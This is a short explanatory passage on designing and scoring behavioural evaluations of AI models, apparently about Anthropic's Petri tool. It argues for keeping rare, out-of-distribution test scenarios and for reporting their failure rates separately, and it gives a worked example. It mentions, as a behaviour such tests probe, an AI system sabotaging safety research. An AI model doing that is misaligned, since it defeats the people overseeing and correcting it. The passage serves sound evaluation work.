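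Some scenarios should be unlike current use. When Anthropic writes scenarios for Petri, it deliberately considers out-of-distribution situations, including those involving behaviors that may matter only for more capable models. No sample of past chats will contain an AI system with an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and removing such scenarios to improve precision would leave those situations untested. The approach of Souly and colleagues suits these scenarios better. The developer can run ordinary tasks through the same simulation to check whether the environment is convincing, and separately explain how the unusual task could arise.

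Results for rare scenarios also need to be reported separately. If a dataset has 900 representative prompts with a 1% failure rate and 100 rare scenarios with a 40% failure rate, the combined rate is 4.9%. With 300 rare scenarios, it would be about 11%, even though the model is the same. Anthropic cautions that Petri's absolute scores have this problem because they depend on the largely arbitrary number of scenarios that could bring out each behavior.
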